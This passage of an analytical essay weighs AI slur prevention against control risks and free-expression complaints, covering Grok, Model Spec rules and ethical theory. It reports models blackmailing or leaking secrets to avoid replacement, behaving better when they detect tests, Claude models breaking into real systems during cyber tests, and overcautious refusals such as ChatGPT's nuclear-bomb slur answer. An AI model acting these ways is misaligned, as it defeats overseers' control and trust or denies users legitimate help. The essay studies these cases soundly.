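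Another reading is that Grok did roughly what xAI told it to do. If xAI's account of the restored instructions is right, Grok's offensive replies to hostile threads look more like the result of following a reckless instruction than of defying its developer. MIRI's memo mentions only the published line about politically incorrect claims, not the instructions xAI blamed.

Even so, nobody at xAI is known to have wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The company seems to have wanted a chatbot that was ruder and less cautious than its rivals, and the change moved Grok much too far in that direction. If Musk was right about how hard the balance was to find, the case supports a modest version of the argument, in which developers can push a model towards a type of behaviour but cannot reliably predict how far it will go, so their control is not enough to make it safe.

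Carelessness is still a large part of the explanation. Other companies used the same general methods without a comparable episode, and basic testing would probably have caught the fault. Musk also had a reason to present the problem as hard, since that sounds better than admitting that his company had released untested instructions. MIRI could reply that those other companies do not understand their models either and have merely asked them for safer things. That may be true, but it needs other evidence, because the Grok episode could be explained either by a technology that nobody can control or by a company that did not try very hard.

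### Better evidence about control

Most of MIRI's memo is about behaviour closer to what people fear from AI than slurs are. It cites 2025 experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models from every developer tested sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets to avoid replacement or achieve a goal. The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers had removed the harmless ways of doing either. Schoen and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a test and behaved better because of it, which makes good test results harder to trust.

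Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that year in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

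In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. No user had coaxed the models into misbehaving, and Anthropic had not wanted them to attack real systems. So the incidents are much better evidence about whether developers can control their models than a slur produced on request, even if the models had reason to think that nothing they attacked was real.

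In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) nevertheless put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again judged the risk from misaligned models to be low. It lists several ways this judgement could be wrong, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

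METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that judgement in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

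If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. These reviews support Alexander's conclusion more than any slur does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that leading developers admit they cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it.

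### Do the two concerns compete for attention?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks Bender and Hanna's complaint about distraction into causal steps and questions whether talk of extinction has the effects that critics attribute to it. Technology executives have a great deal of influence over AI policy, for instance, but powerful companies have that kind of influence in many industries. Many people who worry about extinction also worry about present harms, and their warnings can add to the case for regulating AI now.

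Häggström points out that the total attention to AI's dangers need not be fixed. If the total grows enough, present harms can get more attention even as their share of it shrinks. Suppose that newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms. If warnings of extinction raise the total to 200 and reduce the share about present harms to 40%, present harms will get 80 articles, a third more than before.

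Häggström describes two early attempts to test how discussion of extinction risk from AI affects support for work on its present harms. Grunewald found that measures of attention and resources for this work rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after extinction became a major news story that spring. ChatGPT was also spreading quickly, which could explain the increase by itself. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI gave more support to dealing with present problems.

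Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on a larger scale. In three online experiments, they showed different accounts of AI's risks to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

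This is good evidence about public opinion, but Bender and Hanna were also worried about regulators. Survey participants can be concerned about every risk at once, while ministers have limited time and foundations have limited budgets.

News coverage of AI also pays more attention to other risks than to extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage in 27 countries and found that societal risks received the most attention, followed by risks to legal rights. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. The sample was in English and left out Latin America.

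Academic research gives the critics more support. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences from their titles and abstracts. Safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35 papers, by the study's totals) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking research on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the study, eight mentioned race and none made it central. More than half of the 254 papers focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

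Part of this separation comes from how the study sorted papers. It put each paper in a single category, and its definitions placed discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper mainly about racist chatbots would have counted as ethics even if its writers thought of it as safety research. But the definitions cannot explain why only three of the 254 papers on race described racial harm in safety terms. The two literatures are far apart, but that doesn't show that one has taken resources from the other. The total number of papers nearly tripled in those years, so a field could lose share and still grow.

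Funding might be the best test of whether concern about extinction takes resources from work on discrimination, but the evidence is thin. A guest on The Good Robot, a podcast about technology and feminism, said that work on equality and AI receives much less funding than work on existential risk, but gave no figures. Even a large gap would not show that one cause had taken money from the other, since the donors might never have paid for research on racism. Researchers would need to follow individual funders and regulators and see whether those that took up extinction risk then did less about discrimination.

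Häggström thinks the hostility between the two groups is uneven. He admits that his sympathies lie mostly with safety research, but he finds that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. Dismissive remarks also come from the safety side. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". The study also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calling machines that replace humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Häggström gives the rest of the sentence, where Hinton adds that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

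### How far the same remedies serve both

Both sides want companies to do many of the same things. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas find that both support stronger regulation and impact assessments, and that both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for much of the trouble. The two sides also have a political reason to cooperate. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* concludes that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, but that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs.

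Testing, disclosure and accountability would have helped with Grok. Outside testers could have tried the new instructions on hostile threads before release, and researchers could have checked xAI's explanation against a complete public record of the instructions. METR's reviewers had a similar problem on a more serious subject, because they had to judge Anthropic's safety from a report Anthropic had written. A rule that gave independent testers access to models and internal records, and stopped companies from vetoing the results, would help people worried about racism or extinction.

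There is less agreement about what the testers should look for. Leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers require them to act, typically cyberattacks, loss of control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Silva reports that most of these frameworks don't require action on racial discrimination. Nvidia's does cover "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Under most of the others, a company could release a model that marks down Black job applicants and still comply with its framework.

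Some remedies also address only one of the two concerns. A filter that blocks a list of slurs would spare some people an insult but would not help anyone detect whether a model conceals its goals. The coordinated halt to the race for more powerful AI that MIRI's memo discusses would leave today's chatbots as they are. Bristow and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to values, because one group prioritizes people who are already disadvantaged and the other prioritizes the greatest number of people, including future generations.

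A single experiment could test whether a model uses slurs or breaks rules more often when it seems to be unobserved. Testers would give it the same hostile threads and the same opportunities to break rules twice, once in what looks like a test and once in what looks like ordinary use. If it did either more often in what looked like ordinary use, the company's published results would understate that problem.

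## Whether preventing slurs costs too much of AI's benefit

Some people think companies already do too much to prevent offensive output. They argue that a model trained not to offend becomes less truthful, refuses useful work or takes one side in politics.

### The complaint about "woke" AI

In December 2022 Musk wrote that training AI to be "woke", which he equated with training it to lie, was a "deadly" danger. He seems to think that a model taught to avoid unwelcome facts about race or sex may learn to avoid other facts too.

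The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a different argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He accepts that some content, such as incitement to violence, should be off limits. But he predicts that once companies restrict even one hurtful word, government agencies and pressure groups will demand more and more restrictions. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks censorship of AI matters more than censorship of social media. Vice President JD Vance took up the theme at a summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that AI "must remain free from ideological bias".

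People of any political view could share a version of this fear. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) warns that whoever controls a popular model's output controls what its users read. Its example is Grok searching for Musk's opinion before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians.

The critics' best evidence on truthfulness is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. The tuning was meant to make pictures more diverse, not to prevent slurs, but the factual error came directly from an attempt to avoid bias.

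In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 political tests, and most of the models scored left of centre. Base models showed no clear leaning, which suggests that post-training causes the slant, but their answers were often too incoherent to confirm this. Post-training also teaches models much besides avoiding slurs. To isolate the effect of preventing slurs, researchers would have to train two copies of a base model identically, except that only one is taught not to produce slurs, and then compare their answers to factual and political questions.

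Andreessen's prediction can be compared with the history of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the first version, from May 2024, discouraging hate was a default, which developers and users could override, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports, this had hardened into a platform rule to avoid hateful content, which ranks above any developer or user request. Yet *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, says the same version "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom", and under a later one, the model should never avoid a topic solely because it is controversial. OpenAI tightened its rules on abuse while allowing more discussion, which is not the steady spread of censorship that Andreessen expected. It is only one company, though, and it was under political pressure to loosen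 its rules.

### What refusals cost users

Defenders of the restrictions reply that users lose very little when they can't get a racist joke from a chatbot, while people it insults may stop using it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argues for making AI available to more people so that they can benefit in areas such as health and education. An AI tutor that used slurs against some of its pupils would work against that aim. The defenders' argument is plausible, but there is little data on how many people stop using a chatbot after it insults them.

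Companies also have selfish reasons for making their models refuse to produce slurs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That motive doesn't increase what users lose from the refusals.

The people who lose from preventing slurs are those with a good reason to handle offensive text, such as novelists, historians and moderators. How much they lose depends on how well the model distinguishes their requests from those meant to insult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 requests in every million call for a slur, 150 from users who want to insult someone and 50 from users with a legitimate purpose. A model that refuses all 200 fails the 50 legitimate users. A model that judges each kind correctly 90% of the time fails only 5 of them, but it also writes 15 insults. Better judgement reduces both numbers, and the tests of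 21 models by Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that a model can have low rates of both pointless refusals and unsafe replies.

### The nuclear-bomb question

The best-known example of misplaced caution dates from February 5, 2023. Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, asked ChatGPT whether it was morally acceptable to say a racial slur if that would stop an atomic bomb from going off. ChatGPT answered that it is "never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur", even in that case, and recommended looking for alternatives. Villarreal (2023) reports in *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning' that an AI chatbot won’t utter racist slurs* that Musk replied "Concerning" to Sibarium's screenshot, and that another user, Liv Boeree, thought the screenshot summed up what people mean by "woke institutional capture".

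The critics concluded that OpenAI had taught its model a political taboo so strong that it outweighed millions of lives, and that a system with those priorities would be dangerous if it ever had real power.

Defenders found the scenario absurd. VICE's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* replied that no machine will ever have to choose between using a slur and letting a nuclear war begin. It pointed out that police facial recognition, meanwhile, was helping to put innocent Black people in jail. Villarreal quotes the writer Rafi Schwartz, who mocked Musk and others for panicking over "an entirely made up situation".

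A made-up case can still expose a bad principle, even though the defenders were right about which harm was real. Philosophers use far-fetched cases to find out which of two values comes first, and in this one almost everyone would put the lives first. ChatGPT's answer was wrong. Speaking a slur only as a password is also closer to mentioning the word than using it, because it is not aimed at anyone.

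Less dramatic versions of the problem could also arise now that companies let models operate computers. A school might ask an AI agent to find and delete racist messages, which would require typing the slur into a search box. An agent that followed the principle ChatGPT stated in 2023 would leave the messages in place.

But the critics' second conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. ChatGPT had written about what a person ought to do, and what a model writes about right and wrong can differ from what it does. Some of the models that Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data identified with a description of a well-behaved AI and still gave harmful answers. A model could also answer the bomb question correctly and then refuse to type the word. The screenshot also showed only one answer, and ChatGPT's answers vary.

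OpenAI could also have prevented slurs without causing this mistake, because ChatGPT could have answered "yes" without printing one. OpenAI's training had apparently turned a rule about the model's own language into a moral judgement about what other people may say in an emergency. Alexander had complained of the same kind of overreach two months earlier.

Testers could simulate the school's request to see whether a model's stated principle affects its behaviour. They would ask the model whether typing the slur is acceptable, have it do the task in a separate session, and repeat both a few hundred times. A control version would use a harmless nonsense word as the search term. If the model completed the control task but not the real one, the taboo would be interfering with its work.

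### How later models answer

In February 2024, people asked Google's Gemini a variant of this question, whether it would be right to misgender the former athlete Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and it answered no.

OpenAI then wrote a similar case into its rules. In an example in the October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war and demands a one-word answer. OpenAI marks "Yes" as correct, and marks both "No" and a reply that calls the question complex as violations. The example illustrates a principle that the model should answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity.

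Models' answers to the original question had already become less absolute. In April 2025, a user asked ChatGPT, Gemini and IBM's Granite a version with ten seconds left on the timer and nobody close enough to hear the slur. Gemini and Granite leaned towards saving the lives, with many qualifications. ChatGPT set out both sides and concluded that the answer depended on how one weighed them. ChatGPT's response would also violate OpenAI's later standard. One answer from each model does not show how often it would respond that way.

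A model that passes OpenAI's example might still fail on others, because a company can easily train a model on a question printed in its own rulebook. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, arguing that many examples added in October 2026 have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The 2025 rules could also stop a model from acting in a real emergency. The ban on hateful content and the instruction to try to prevent imminent real-world harm are both root-level rules, which no developer or user can override. When two root-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. An agent that regarded typing the slur as hateful content might therefore do nothing while the timer ran down. It could avoid the conflict by recognising that the ban covers content directed at a group, and that a password isn't directed at one.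 But Gligorić and colleagues found that language models often confuse using a word with mentioning it.

### The federal order of July 2025

The misgendering answer soon appeared in US policy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites that answer as an example of the problem, along with an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to the private market.

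The order requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. It also requires them to be politically neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology.

Neither condition requires a model to produce slurs, and a ban that protects every group equally looks compatible with both. OpenAI's examples are consistent with such a ban. Its model should decline to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, and should leave "no white people" out of an advertisement for a roommate. A developer whose model protected some groups more than others would be easier to accuse of bias, and researchers have found uneven refusals in several models.

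Critics of the order can object that singling out one side's ideas as dogma is hardly neutral, and that vendors may try to please whichever administration is buying. Supporters can answer that any customer may specify what it wants, and that the order lets vendors meet the neutrality condition by disclosing documents such as system prompts.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. They must put both conditions into their contracts for language models and update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The minimum requirements focus more on a company's paperwork than on its model's answers. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report output that breaks the conditions.

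Grok was an early test of the order. In August 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and several allies urged the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, partly because they thought it failed the order's conditions. The next month, the General Services Administration made it available to agencies. xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which looks like the kind of steering the order forbids. But xAI had published that instruction, and the order may allow such steering if it is disclosed.

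### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's 2025 ban covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. The examples in the Spec show what the company allows and what it prohibits.

| Request | Response that OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Ideas for taunting a schoolmate for being gay | Decline, and offer jokes that put nobody down |
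| A roommate advertisement that excludes white people | Write it without the exclusion |
| A roommate advertisement that excludes parents | Write it as requested |
| A roast of the user, a short and balding professor | Write it |
| Average SAT scores by ethnicity | Give the figures, with some context |
| An example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", and why it is harmful | Quote it, label it as propaganda and explain the harm |

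The last example illustrates the exception for quotation and teaching, which lets the model reproduce hateful material for critical, analytical or educational purposes without endorsing it. OpenAI counts the same quotation as a violation if the model merely calls it a common slogan of the time. A history teacher can therefore get the text, as long as some explanation comes with it.

The Spec is less clear about fiction. Its rule on hateful content, unlike its rule on erotica and gore, has no express exception for artistic contexts. Under another rule, the model should help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view, but that rule has less authority than the ban. A novelist whose scene exposes a bigot could argue that the scene is critical of bigotry. A racist tirade that nobody in the story challenges would be harder to justify.

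The Spec has a similar gap on translation. It lets the model translate, summarise or classify material that the user supplies, and OpenAI mentions content moderation as a legitimate reason. But this permission overrides only the rules on "restricted" and "sensitive" content, such as personal data and erotica, and hateful content falls under a separate rule. On a strict reading, someone who wanted a racist threat translated for the police would have to rely on the exception for analysis.

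In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value combines firm safety boundaries with attention to the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged and the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The ban on hateful content and its exceptions have therefore probably survived in substance.

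The stated purpose of the change is relevant to the bomb question. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, and ChatGPT lacked that judgement in 2023. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic relies on judgement even more. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The version published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which includes helping with weapons capable of mass casualties and creating child sexual abuse material, but not producing hateful content. Claude is supposed to weigh considerations such as equal treatment, creative expression and access to information, and the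 constitution warns against refusing to engage with hypotheticals or fiction.

It therefore needs no separate exceptions for quotation, teaching or novels, since Claude should take the purpose of a request into account. A novelist might do better under this approach than under OpenAI's ban. But an outsider would find it harder to predict what Claude will do, or to prove that it has broken a rule. Anthropic's usage policy, which binds customers rather than the model, does prohibit using Claude to promote hatred or discrimination.

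### Do large benefits answer the people who are harmed?

Carlini asks whether the benefits of language models as a whole outweigh their harms, but he does not discuss slurs. The harms he lists include higher electricity bills, encouragement of suicide, job losses, surveillance and possibly human extinction. He weighs these against the hopes of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who foresees the elimination of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. Carlini concludes "I don't know", though he sees a really good chance that the models will prove extremely valuable. He works for Anthropic and tells readers to take into account that he would profit from its success.

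A model can help with cancer research without insulting anyone, so it is a mistake to compare the harm of a slur, which looks trivial next to a cure for cancer, with the total benefit of AI. The relevant comparison is with whatever benefit a precaution would remove, because a company chooses between a model with that precaution and the same model without it.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a chatbot is worth 100 points a year to each of a million users, but that 20,000 of them belong to a group it sometimes insults, and each of those loses 10 points as a result. The harm totals 200,000 points, or 0.2% of the benefit. A precaution that prevented all of this harm but made the chatbot worse by 0.05 points for everyone would reduce the benefit by only 50,000 points, so it would be well worth having even though the harm is small compared with the total benefit. If the precaution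 instead made the chatbot worse by a full point for everyone, the loss would be a million points, and by this measure the precaution would not be worth having.

Some philosophers think that adding up gains and losses is the wrong method in such a case. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that it ignores the distinction between persons, because one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. Carlini's comparison with a coal-fired power station illustrates the problem, since a whole region gets the electricity while the families next to the plant get the soot. Carlini himself uses the comparison to argue that people worried about present harms and people worried about future harms should be allies.

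As an alternative, T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) compares individuals' complaints one at a time. In one example, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and saving him at once would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon argues that the station must save him immediately however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

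By this standard, even the precaution that gives up more of the benefit is justified. It leaves each user who would have been insulted with 99 points instead of 90, and everyone else with 99 instead of 100. Losing nine points gives a person a stronger complaint than losing one, no matter how many people lose one. But most slurs are much less serious than electric shocks, and Scanlon allows the number of people affected to matter more when the losses on both sides are small and similar.

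On the same figures, an insulted user with 90 points is still far better off than she would be with no chatbot, so she has little reason to object to its existence. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging a risky policy by what each person could expect from it in advance. She might well accept the technology on that test, insults included. But she could still object if the company had skipped a precaution that would have left other users almost as well off.

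This answer also assumes that she receives the full benefit. Some groups could get much less than the average of 100 points, perhaps because the model handles their dialect badly or refuses harmless requests that mention their religion. If the members of such a group got 8 points each and lost 10 to insults, they would be worse off than without the chatbot, however much the other 980,000 users gained.
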